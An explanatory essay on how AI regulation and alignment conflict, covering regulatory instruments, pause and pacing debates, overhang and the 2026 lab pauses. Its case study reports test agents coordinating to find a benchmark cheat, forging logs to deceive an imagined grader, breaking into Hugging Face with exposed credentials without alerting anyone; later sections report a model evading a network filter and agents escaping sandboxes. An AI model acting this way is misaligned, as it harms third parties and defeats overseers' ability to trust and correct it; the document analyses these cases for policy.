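# Regulating AI development and aligning AI systems: where the two conflict

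## What regulation can act on and what alignment requires

AI regulation consists of the laws and official rules that govern how companies and other organisations build, release and use artificial intelligence. AI alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its designers, or other specified people, intend, and the term also refers to research on achieving this. Regulation acts on the people and companies around a system, while alignment concerns the system itself. Many proposals for governing advanced AI combine the two by having a government allow a company to train or sell a more powerful model only after the company has shown that the model is safe. These proposals need a test of alignment that officials could apply and courts could uphold, which researchers do not yet have.

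The dispute mostly concerns frontier models (the most capable models of their time) and the few companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies' current models also run as agents, which write and run software to carry out a task over hours or days with little human supervision.

### Alignment and misalignment

In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) traces the modern field of alignment to that warning. Researchers separate alignment from capability, which is what a system can do regardless of what it is inclined to do. For example, a model may be able to break into a bank's computers but decline whenever someone asks it to.

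Developers cannot write an intention directly into a model. In one common method, people compare the model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. For tasks with a checkable result, such as programming, software assigns the score. In both cases the score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants, and a model can learn to earn it without doing the work. Researchers call this reward hacking. It is one source of misalignment, which means behaviour or aims that depart from the specified intention. Großmann points out that harm is a poor test of misalignment, because an aligned system can cause an accident and a misaligned one may do no damage.

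### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented case of misalignment so far dates from July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could attack computer systems. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, and the other was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent must use a known weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves the break-in. The instructions allowed only the specified weakness and warned that any other route would count as a failure. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber work to see the models' full ability. It ran each agent in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep the agent away from the internet and from other agents.

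Many of the tasks had no solution. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model has ever solved 198 of them, and 93 percent of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another were among those 198.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what followed. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates frontier models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. On July 8 an agent that had concluded that its task was impossible asked for ideas in the folder names of a shared software repository, where other agents could see them. Others replied, and over the next days roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through this improvised message board. According to a short summary by Greenblatt (2026) under the same title, the agents found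 a universal cheat within the first four hours. They had worked out how the test generates its flags and could produce the right one for any task.

The agents could have submitted those flags and passed. But they had read the research paper behind ExploitGym, and their chains of thought (the working notes a model writes before acting) show that they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended weakness. OpenAI ran no such check, but the agents spent days trying to defeat it. Some tried to forge their own logs, and others looked for clues to how the scorer worked. On July 10, one of them found login credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, exposed on the internet. The next day, an agent uploaded a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's servers disclose private data, and about 700 agents joined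 the attack. By OpenAI's count, they ran code on 41 production "workers", the processes that handle datasets for Hugging Face's users, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own side on July 19.

The two investigations differ somewhat on the agents' reasons. Wijk and colleagues had software classify the chains of thought of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It listed information about the scorer, or access to it, as a reason for 97 of them, solutions or records of other agents' attempts for 89, and helping their "peers" for 21. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 percent. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for the answers online. The gap is smaller than it looks, since Wijk and colleagues call the two motives hard to tell apart and did not inspect the classifications closely.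 The difference still matters for alignment, because copying answers spoils a test, but agents that habitually study a grader in order to deceive it could spoil the safety tests a regulator would rely on. The investigators found very little sign that the agents tried to deceive people, as distinct from automated graders.

The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

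This was misalignment in the narrow sense, because the agents departed from an intention OpenAI had fixed in advance. No one had asked them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI traces part of the behaviour to its own training. In one exercise, an agent that had to recreate a program without seeing the original used a flaw in the set-up to copy it, and was rewarded. During one of the training runs that produced the research model, agents probed off-limits infrastructure increasingly often. OpenAI found this by reviewing its records after the attack.

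### Where a regulator can intervene

The law can act on a frontier model at five stages. The first is chips, the specialised processors that do the calculation. They are physical goods from a few suppliers, so a government can count them and restrict their sale. The second is the training run, the computation that produces the model. Its size, known as compute, is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The third is internal deployment, when the developer uses the model in its own work, before or without releasing it publicly. The fourth is release, when the developer offers the model to customers or publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model and allow anyone to run it. The last is use, such as when a bank scores loan applications with the model or a hospital reads scans with it.

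The early stages are easier to measure, but they reveal the least about alignment. Counting chips or FLOP doesn't show what a model will do when its task turns out to be impossible. Its behaviour can be observed only once it runs, and by then it may be running inside a company, where officials can't see it, or in millions of places at once. The July incident happened at the middle stage, when a model is in use inside a company. About 95 percent of the agents were copies of the research model, so a rule that applied only on release, or only to customers' uses, would not have covered most of the attack.

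At each stage a legislator can choose among six basic instruments, which ask very different amounts of the authority that applies them.

| Instrument | What it does | What the authority must be able to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Obliges developers to publish or report stated facts, such as test results, safety plans and incidents | That the information is complete and true |
| Registration | Obliges developers to enter themselves, their models or their training runs on an official list | Who falls under the duty |
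| Licensing | Forbids training or release without prior permission | That this model, or this developer, meets a standard of safety |
| Auditing | Sends an outside assessor to examine records, systems and conduct | What the assessor should compare them with |
| Liability | Lets injured parties claim damages afterwards | Who caused the harm and, under many rules, who was careless |
| Prohibition | Forbids an act or a product outright | That the forbidden thing has occurred |

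Disclosure works without any agreed measure of alignment, because a company can report what it tested and found and let readers judge the results. Licensing needs such a measure, because an official must grant or refuse the license. Liability doesn't require prediction, but it is hard to assign in a case like July's, where several parties were involved in the events that led to the damage. The agents used a previously unknown flaw in the software repository, credentials that Hugging Face's users had left exposed, and a rented sandbox at the cloud company Modal. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, said that a customer had left an opening through which anyone on the internet could run code in that customer's sandboxes. A court would have to divide the blame among the parties involved, and then decide whether OpenAI should have foreseen what its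 agents would do.

### Regulating development and regulating use

The five stages divide into the development of AI, which includes chips, training runs and most of what happens inside the laboratory, and its use, which is what people do with finished systems. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, a Hoover Institution working paper, argues that much of the public debate fails to distinguish the two. He regards the regulation of use as feasible and already under way in hiring, lending, medical diagnosis and policing. A national authority knows the employers and hospitals on its territory and can apply its existing discrimination or negligence laws to them.

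He argues that development cannot be controlled this way. The knowledge is public, and anyone can rent computing power. From outside, a training run looks like the computation for a weather forecast, and a finished model is a file that someone can copy in seconds. He concludes that a country can oversee the developers within its borders but cannot decide which capabilities will exist. He also concludes that advocates of rules on development rely on the success of rules on use to make their proposals seem credible.

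The distinction is sound, and it explains why the same government can be strict about AI in hiring and permissive about training. Koonin's account of AI development is less convincing. He describes the frontier as the work of dozens of nations and hundreds of institutions, yet two paragraphs earlier he calls the concentration of frontier models in a few private companies a legitimate concern. If the second description is right, a government that hosts those companies can regulate much of what matters, though not all of it. The July incident also suggests this, because the tests that led to it ran at a single company, in an environment the company had built. National rules on internal testing would not have needed any foreign state's consent.

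### Too early, too late, or without proof

The difficulty of deciding when to regulate a new technology is known as the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy who gave it its classic form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society can change it easily, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

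Gary Marchant, an American legal scholar, described a related difficulty in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011). His pacing problem is a matter of relative speed. Legislators write laws for the technology that they see in front of them, the technology moves on, and the legislatures, agencies and courts that would have to update the law have themselves become slower. (Pacing in the current AI debate means something else, a deliberate slowing of the technology.)

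A third version comes from the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific assessment prepared for governments by an international panel under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report introduced the "evidence dilemma": because AI sometimes advances in sudden steps, policymakers must often weigh a risk before much research on it exists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The 2025 edition also describes two partial remedies already in use. Some developers and governments set specific safeguards that take effect when new evidence of risk appears, and some rules require developers to supply evidence of safety before they release a model. Such rules move the burden of proof from the state to the company, but they do not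 specify what would count as proof.

The pacing problem can become large in the time it takes to pass a single law. One measure of what AI can do is the length of the tasks it can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need for them. Suppose that this length doubles every four months and that a law takes 18 months from first draft to entry into force. Task length would then double 4.5 times, growing by a factor of 2^(18/4), or about 23. If AI systems could complete one-hour tasks when drafting began, they could complete tasks of nearly three working days by the time the law took effect.

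The four-month doubling time is an assumption, and task length is only one measure of capability. But the conclusion does not depend on the exact rate. If task length doubled every eight months instead, tasks would still become almost five times as long before the law applied. Eighteen months is also quick for a law of this kind. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force in August 2024, with its first duties applying months later.

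Collingridge's assumption that time brings knowledge holds only in part for alignment, because developers usually replace a model before researchers understand how it behaves.

### The conflict, step by step

The tension between regulation and alignment comes down to a short chain of reasoning.

1. A legal duty attaches to some property of a product or an act. Legislators must define the property, an authority must measure it, and a company must be able to show that it has complied.
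2. Alignment is a relation between a system and somebody's intention, and people disagree about whose intention counts and how broadly to read it.
3. Even with an agreed intention, a test samples a model's behaviour in some situations, while the public cares about its behaviour in all of them.
4. Every new model comes out of a new training process, so a good result for one model is weak evidence about its successor.
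5. Legislators therefore write rules about things that they can measure, such as compute, documents and published tests, and a company can satisfy all of these with a misaligned model.

Großmann objects most strongly to the second step. "Alignment" may refer to a user's instructions, to what the user meant, to the user's preferences or interests, or to human values at large, and improving alignment with one of these can worsen alignment with another. Judging by results would make the authority's problem worse, because almost any bad outcome can be called "unintended" afterwards. He imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. By the standards of the day, it did what its makers wanted. If transformers one day caused great harm, a standard based on outcomes would classify that system as misaligned decades later, and no company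 could comply with such a duty.

Großmann's argument is strong against any law that would require models to be "aligned with human values", but weaker against narrow duties. The July agents had a written instruction about which weakness to use, and their notes show that they knew where its limits were. A legislator can define "entered a third party's computers without permission" without settling any question of moral philosophy. Großmann also accepts that narrow, well-specified objectives are achievable under restricted conditions. But an official cannot use a narrow duty to predict which model will break it, and a licence has to be based on that prediction.

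OpenAI's testing after July illustrates how difficult measurement is. The company built a new test of how readily its models attack outside infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. When it ran the test with the instructions and software that surround its commercial products, the tendency fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI presents this as reassurance for its customers, and it does offer them some. But a regulator faces an awkward choice between the two results, because the same weights produced both, and the dangerous one came from the conditions under which OpenAI did its own research.

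The investigation itself is the other illustration. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts with unedited chains of thought, six days on OpenAI's premises and about $400,000 in computing credits, far more than an inspector could expect in a routine case. They could not question the research model. Because the transcripts were so long, the investigators left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and they say they cannot rule out that it misled them.

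OpenAI's report also gives an example of the fourth step. Agents had begun leaving each other messages during training in May, and the research model was partly trained while that channel and an accidental route to the internet were open. OpenAI believes that this training reinforced the habit. No one could have predicted it from an earlier model's clean record.

### How each helps the other

Regulation can also support alignment. Governments can pay for alignment research that no company has a commercial reason to do, and they can require companies to do such research and let others check the results. The July investigation took place because OpenAI invited it. OpenAI set the dates, agreed the questions in advance, and could strike non-public information from the published text. Wijk and colleagues praise OpenAI's openness, but they write that the fear of discouraging other companies from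 inviting outsiders affected some of their drafting decisions. Investigators with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about that.

Rules can also give companies more time for safety work. A company that delays a model to do this work risks losing customers to a rival that doesn't delay, and a duty that binds both removes much of that risk. Amodei (2026) makes a version of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. As head of Anthropic, he has an interest in what his competitors must do, and he asks governments to require them to give outside evaluators continuing access, as his company has promised to do. He adds that some agreements between companies to slow down are legally difficult without government support.

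Alignment also helps regulation. If a model reliably does what its developer intends, the developer can instruct it to obey the law, so a duty on the company has some effect on the model's behavior. Inspectors will also need such models for their own work if future cases involve as much evidence as there was in July.

People who accept most of this still draw four different conclusions. Some want a halt to the training of more capable models until a stated condition is met. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, would wait until someone has solved alignment. Amodei and others favour pacing, which slows the growth of capability so that safety work can keep up. A third group would regulate only the use of AI, not its training, because they think no state can control training alone. A fourth group would keep advancing because they expect to gain more from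 the benefits of AI and national leadership in it than from restraint. Their view is close to the "light touch" policy that Koonin attributes to the Trump administration.

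## Whether slower development gives alignment the time it needs

Halting or slowing AI development gives alignment researchers more time, but it is worthwhile only if they can use that time. People disagree about how much time the work needs, whether it can continue without newer models, and how much of the delay would remain once the halt or slowdown ends. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their own training, which adds a little evidence to the arguments.

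### The case for a halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) makes the most detailed case that alignment needs more time. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a worldwide stop to work on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. They note that developers cannot write a goal directly into a model and have not solved even the easier alignment problems. Users can still trick frontier models into producing what developers forbid, and models still cheat on tasks and lie to users despite efforts to prevent it. They expect the harder problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure.

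They therefore want a halt that lasts as long as the research takes, "potentially decades". They think a short national pause would achieve little. If the United States stopped alone, they estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the two countries agreed to stop but no one enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

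Scher and colleagues admit that a halt would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 percent, and governments impose strict safety measures on nuclear plants against risks hundreds of times less likely. The nuclear estimates are better grounded, because engineers can estimate a reactor's failure rate from its parts and operating record, while the 10 percent summarises opinions. But the argument doesn't depend on the exact number, since a much lower one would still be far above what regulators tolerate elsewhere.

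In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. According to the progressive news site Common Dreams, the bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities, and would pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations are in place. MIRI's pause would last until a scientific result is reached, but this one would end once the regulations were in place, and Congress could finish those without any progress on alignment. The bill would also apply only in the United States. If MIRI's six-month estimate is right, a pause there alone would hold back the world's most capable models for about six months at most.

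Some people think a halt could remove the need for alignment. *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* argues that one aligned system doesn't protect anyone from an unaligned one that somebody else builds later. Even if alignment succeeded, governments would still need rules to keep dangerous systems away from careless developers, and a government that can deny such systems to almost everyone can deny them to everyone. A reader objected that an aligned system could help detect and prevent dangerous ones. The author replied that only a state could lawfully use it to stop other people from building AI, so the rules would have to come first. The reasoning is sound, but it requires the rules to hold indefinitely while chips get cheaper and methods improve, whereas a halt meant to give researchers time has to hold only until they succeed.

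### The case for pacing

Amodei thinks the pause proposals of 2023 made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently as agents or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. Studying their alignment, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models can do these things, and he thinks studying them can give almost endless insight into how training goes right or wrong. He believes the risk would fall greatly if slowing down gave researchers an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and they used that time to work on alignment.

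Anthropic has long held the premise of this argument, that alignment research needs capable models. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* described a project there in 2023 to build a deliberately deceptive version of its model Claude and see whether standard training would remove the deception. The researchers gave the model a public goal, such as being helpful, and a hidden one, to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible. Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders, thought the training might work, because deceiving people is inefficient, and warned his colleagues not to assume otherwise. They could not settle the question without a model able to deceive. A year later Amodei told TIME's *Inside Anthropic* that the dangers of AI were "an empirical question", and that answering it required building powerful systems. The premise was then a reason to keep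 building, but now that the models exist, he uses it as a reason to slow down and study them.

Amodei (2026) still rejects a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build AI safely, though Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the worry about authoritarian states appears to concern a pause that China does not join. He finds no explanation of why Amodei believes that AI can be built safely, or of how Anthropic would notice if it couldn't. He asks Amodei to say plainly whether he would want an indefinite pause that included every relevant party, since the answer would show whether Amodei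 prefers pacing or merely thinks it is the most he can get.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks that pacing is far too weak. He had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In this comparison, Amodei proposed slowing to about 50, when the only safe course was to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) raises the 50 to 85 because Anthropic promised not to use a new frontier model to improve future models' capabilities for the first 14 days after training it. He assumes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point where nobody can stop it, and that no progress happens during the 14-day waits. On those assumptions, the promise adds 6 × 14 = 84 days.

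The sum is correct, but it covers only what Anthropic promises to do alone. Amodei also wants a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days. On Häggström's assumptions, that would add up to a delay of 360 to 540 days, near the lower end of the "year or two" that Amodei hopes for. Häggström's moral objection still applies to the longer delay, because he thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do. Common Dreams quotes a more practical complaint from Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI, who says nothing in Amodei's proposals would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today".

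### The case against slowing down

The best-known statement of the opposing view is Nora Belrose's essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), written about half a year after an open letter called for a six-month pause on large training runs. Belrose, then a researcher at the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, argued that alignment research advances by trial and error on real systems. In her account, before OpenAI's GPT-3 appeared in 2020, researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on and mostly produced theory and philosophical argument, and a pause would push the field back towards those conditions. She also thought that alignment was keeping up with capability fairly well, and she expected a pause to move development to less careful countries and to end in a sudden jump in capability.

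Her judgement that alignment was keeping up looks much weaker after the summer of 2026. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model* lists disclosures, made within two months of each other, by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google that their models had broken into other organisations' systems in connection with cybersecurity tests. Her point about trial and error has held up better, although the best-known person to use it now draws the opposite conclusion from it.

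Later opponents make narrower claims. Amodei opposes stopping but asks for a slower pace. *Against SURA*, an essay the writer Scott Alexander published in autumn 2026, opposes the idea that AI companies or their employees should "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Mowshowitz, Häggström and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, support it. The dispute is mainly about who should stop first and on what terms. A person can oppose a unilateral stop and still think that a stop by everyone would help alignment.

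Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, observed that people who feared extinction from AI had spent some fifteen years trying to design a perfectly safe superintelligence, yet dismissed slowing AI as hopelessly ambitious because many people would have to coordinate. She thinks people should be equally ambitious about both tasks. She also lists valuable technologies that societies have held back out of caution. The US Food and Drug Administration barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year. Biologists agreed on a moratorium on some early genetic engineering. Countries barely pursue human cloning, though she knows of no international agreement that forbids it.

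Grace's examples refute the claim that nobody can restrain a profitable technology. They are weaker evidence about a technology that governments regard as a source of military and economic power, since a country that goes without cloning gives up very little to its rivals. Grace also observes, more usefully here, that people tend to treat a temporary delay as worthless when they should ask how long it would last and what it would achieve. She claims only that slowing down some AI research is probably a good idea and deserves careful thought.

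### Research that needs the models a rule would delay

Alignment researchers study how models behave, and some behaviours appear only once models are capable enough. Researchers learned from the Hugging Face attack how agents can work together against a grader. A law that delayed the two models involved by a year would have delayed that lesson too.

How much this matters depends on whether researchers already have more misbehaviour on record than they can explain. If they do, the next model would add little to their research, and delaying it would have almost no downside. Amodei's description of current models implies that researchers are in this position. But then his argument supports a temporary halt to new training about as well as a slower pace, and his remaining objections to a halt concern China and the benefits of AI.

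MIRI's position has the opposite difficulty. If the hardest problems appear only in systems much more capable than today's, researchers working during a halt will never observe them and will have to solve them largely by theory, an approach Belrose considered unproductive. Scher and colleagues could reply that observation wouldn't help with a system that can disempower humanity the first time something goes wrong. The two sides disagree about whether the failures of today's models resemble those of future ones closely enough for a fix found now to work later, and nobody can test that in advance.

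The stage at which a rule applies also affects how much research it delays. A limit on training delays the model, so no one can study it. A limit on release lets the developer's staff study the model but shuts out most outside researchers. A limit on using a new model for capability research need not delay alignment work. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary by a software developer, notes that Anthropic's 14-day promise exempts alignment, security and safety work, and objects that the company itself decides what qualifies. Even a company acting in good faith would find the line hard to draw, because training that stops a model from cheating on its tasks also makes it a better product.

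### Overhang

A new model's capability depends roughly on how much computing power its developer uses and how good the training methods are. A ban on large training runs does not stop factories from making chips or people from improving the methods. Chips and better methods accumulate during the ban, and developers can use them all at once when it ends. People who object to pauses call this stored-up capacity an overhang.

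Suppose that better chips and methods together quadruple training capacity each year, and that governments ban new frontier training for two years. The first company to resume can train with 16 times the capacity used for the last model. If a dangerous model would have arrived in three years without the ban, it still does, and researchers have missed the intermediate models they would have learned from. If it would have arrived in one year, the ban delays it by a year, but it then arrives in one large jump. In both cases, the period after the ban is more dangerous than it would have been without the ban.

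This is the worst case, and a ban can avoid parts of it. MIRI's draft treaty would track chips and restrict research into better algorithms, because models of a given size keep improving. This works only if states can police research as well as hardware, which is much more intrusive. Even without these restrictions, a ban might slow the buildup of chips, since companies that can't sell new models have less reason to buy them, although they would still need many to run existing models. Very large training runs go wrong in ways that engineers discover only by attempting them, so a company is unlikely to manage a sixteenfold jump on its first try. A government could also lift the ban in steps, with a period of testing after each, so that companies still build the intermediate models.

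Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks offers a little evidence on the size of the effect. According to Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, Amodei says in a note to his November essay that smaller-scale work continues in the meantime and will recover part of the delay, though far from all of it. This is a company's estimate of its own sacrifice, and six weeks leaves little time for chips and methods to accumulate. Still, it suggests that a pause slows development by less than its announced length.

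### A toy model of time and researchers

How does extra time compare with extra people? Let A be the alignment progress that researchers make before AI reaches a critical level of capability, T the time they have, and N the number of them. A deliberately crude model sets

A = T × √N

The table assumes that alignment progress grows in proportion to time but only with the square root of the number of researchers, because researchers duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others. The square root is a guess, since no one has measured the relationship. The table starts from a runway of 18 months, or about 78 weeks.

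| Change | Gain in progress | Extra researchers needed for the same gain |
|---|---|---|
| 6 more weeks | 8% | 16% |
| 84 more days (Häggström's sum) | 15% | 33% |
| Twice as many researchers | 41% | 100% |
| 12 more months | 67% | 178% |
| 24 more months | 133% | 444% |

In the model, a six-week delay adds about 8 percent to progress, because 84 weeks is 1.08 times 78. Doubling the researchers multiplies progress by √2, or 1.41, as much as seven and a half extra months would. A delay therefore does more good than doubling the researchers only if it is longer than that. Along with its six-week delay, Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees to alignment, security and related work. In the model, moving 100 people does more good than the six-week delay if fewer than about 625 people were doing that work before.

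Several omissions could change these results. The model treats every week as equally productive, but researchers may learn more in a week with a highly capable AI than in a month with a weak one. This leads to one of the objections Grace collected, that the best plan might be to get as close as possible to dangerous AI and stop there. Häggström's fog is the obvious reply, since nobody knows where that point is. The model also assumes that alignment improves by degrees. If alignment is closer to a proof, which is either complete or useless, then 8 percent more work will usually make no difference, but will occasionally be enough to finish it. The model ignores overhang and the months that new researchers need to become useful.

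The model's most serious omission may be that it treats the runway as fixed. In November 2026 METR, whose staff Anthropic had invited to review internal data and interview employees, estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, adds that METR's researchers attribute much of the gain to help from AI. If a doubled pace cut the runway from 18 months to nine, alignment progress in the model would fall by half, and making up the loss would take four times as many researchers. A six-week delay would restore less than a sixth of the lost time. Faster progress on well-specified tasks needn't bring critical capabilities forward at the same rate, but changes of this size can easily outweigh a slowdown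 of a few weeks.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom offers a fuller model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which considers only the interests of people alive today. Most of them will die of age or disease unless medicine improves enormously, so he compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who would otherwise die. Waiting lowers the risk because safety research continues, but some people die in the meantime. Bostrom varies the starting risk, the speed of safety progress and the weight people give to later years of life. For many combinations, the best course is to move quickly to a highly capable system and then pause briefly before using it fully. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

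Unlike the toy model, his model accounts for when a delay happens as well as how long it lasts. Its result depends heavily on whose interests count. Someone who also cares about all the people who might live in later centuries would accept a much longer wait for a small reduction in the risk of extinction.

### AI systems as alignment researchers

The researchers in the formula could be AI models. If models can do alignment research, a company can run thousands of copies, and a few months with good automated researchers might achieve more than years of human work. This is an advantage of pacing over a halt, which would stop the automated researchers from improving. But models also speed up capability research, as METR's estimate shows, so alignment catches up only if companies direct enough of the automated work to it. Anthropic's 14-day rule is an attempt to do that for a short time.

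The most concrete evidence so far comes from computer security. In the autumn, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of their own closed environments. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the agents found flaws unknown to the company, including one in Brotli, a data-compression tool that much web software relies on. OpenAI's researchers had given the agents code and hints. Anthropic reports finding and fixing more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and Amodei says this scale is typical of AI-driven searches across the industry.

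Engineers can usually check the results of security work. An agent either gets out of the sandbox or doesn't, and they can reproduce the route it took. Alignment research often has no such check. If an automated researcher reports that a new training method makes models more honest, someone must still work out whether the models are more honest or have only learned to look honest on the tests, which is the problem alignment researchers had to begin with. A research agent that tried to deceive graders, as the July agents did, could produce wrong findings that pass review. Human reviewers would have to check the work, and running more copies of the agent wouldn't add reviewers.

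### The pauses of 2026

After the July attack, OpenAI suspended frontier models' work in its research clusters wherever a task could run code or use tools with internet access, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It then assessed tasks individually before letting them resume. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scores given to its answers, on the latest models it intended to release. When OpenAI announced this on August 18, its largest planned training run was still on hold, while smaller runs tested the models' behaviour and the new safeguards.

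OpenAI used the time mainly for containment and monitoring. It isolated untrusted code more strictly, tightened its networks and extended automated monitoring to more of its models' tool use. Staff are now supposed to stop any activity that causes a serious alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers. By mid-August, some training and testing of Astra, OpenAI's next model, met the new standards, but many other tasks remained on hold. OpenAI prioritized moving its safety and alignment work into the secured environments, which suggests that the stop had interrupted that work too.

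Anthropic disclosed a similar pause about two weeks later. Nolan (2026) reports that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that became public in late July. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute.

OpenAI's new defences partly failed within weeks. On September 20, an internal model that was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog got around a network filter and put questions to an outside chatbot. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that the monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. The run continued for about another two and a half hours because the automatic shutdown that staff expected did not happen.

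OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days, until October 1. It added two independent blocks, either of which would have prevented that escape, and tested its defences with the teams of agents described above. It judged the result good enough to resume, but accepted that future models may find other gaps. OpenAI also halted the rollout of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on September 28 over concerns about unauthorised behaviour. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified the fixes.

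Anthropic's delay is the only one that did not follow an incident. Amodei announced on November 30 that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, adds that Anthropic had postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes how the company is using the time. Besides the staff transfers and the security fixes, it has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It is improving its pretraining data and reinforcement learning tasks, and it checks whether major new methods would make a model harder to monitor before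 adopting them.

The reported results of all these pauses concern security far more than alignment. The companies report fixing flaws and blocking routes out, which helps because a misaligned model does less damage when it can't escape. No company has reported that a pause made a model's aims more reliable. Anthropic's work on training data and tasks comes closest, but its effect can't be seen until the next model exists. The pauses were also short. The longest with a stated length is six weeks, while Amodei hopes for one or two years and MIRI thinks decades may be necessary. The pauses show that companies can stop and restart parts of their training, but they don't test what a long slowdown would do for alignment.

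Outsiders also can't easily judge Anthropic's delay. Tech Trenches points out that no one outside the company saw the original November date or will see when training begins. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus it filed on October 26, before its stock-market listing. Tech Trenches takes this as a sign that the delay is real, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Meanwhile, Anthropic released two new models on November 9. Amodei says that six weeks is substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also says the delay will continue if the company is not satisfied with its progress by January, though only Anthropic will make that judgment.

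## How competition wears down restraint

A company that delays a model to work on its alignment bears all the resulting losses of customers, staff and investment itself, while the lower risk of disaster benefits everyone, including rivals that didn't wait. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people would do well by cooperating but each has a reason to betray the other. States face a similar choice. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race between the United States and China would leave less time for alignment, divert resources from safety research and make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on it. Officials might even accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind.

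The comparison with the prisoner's dilemma isn't exact, because a company that skimps on safety endangers itself as well as others, and so has some reason to be careful even in a race. How careful it is depends on its rivals, and researchers have built mathematical models of this effect.

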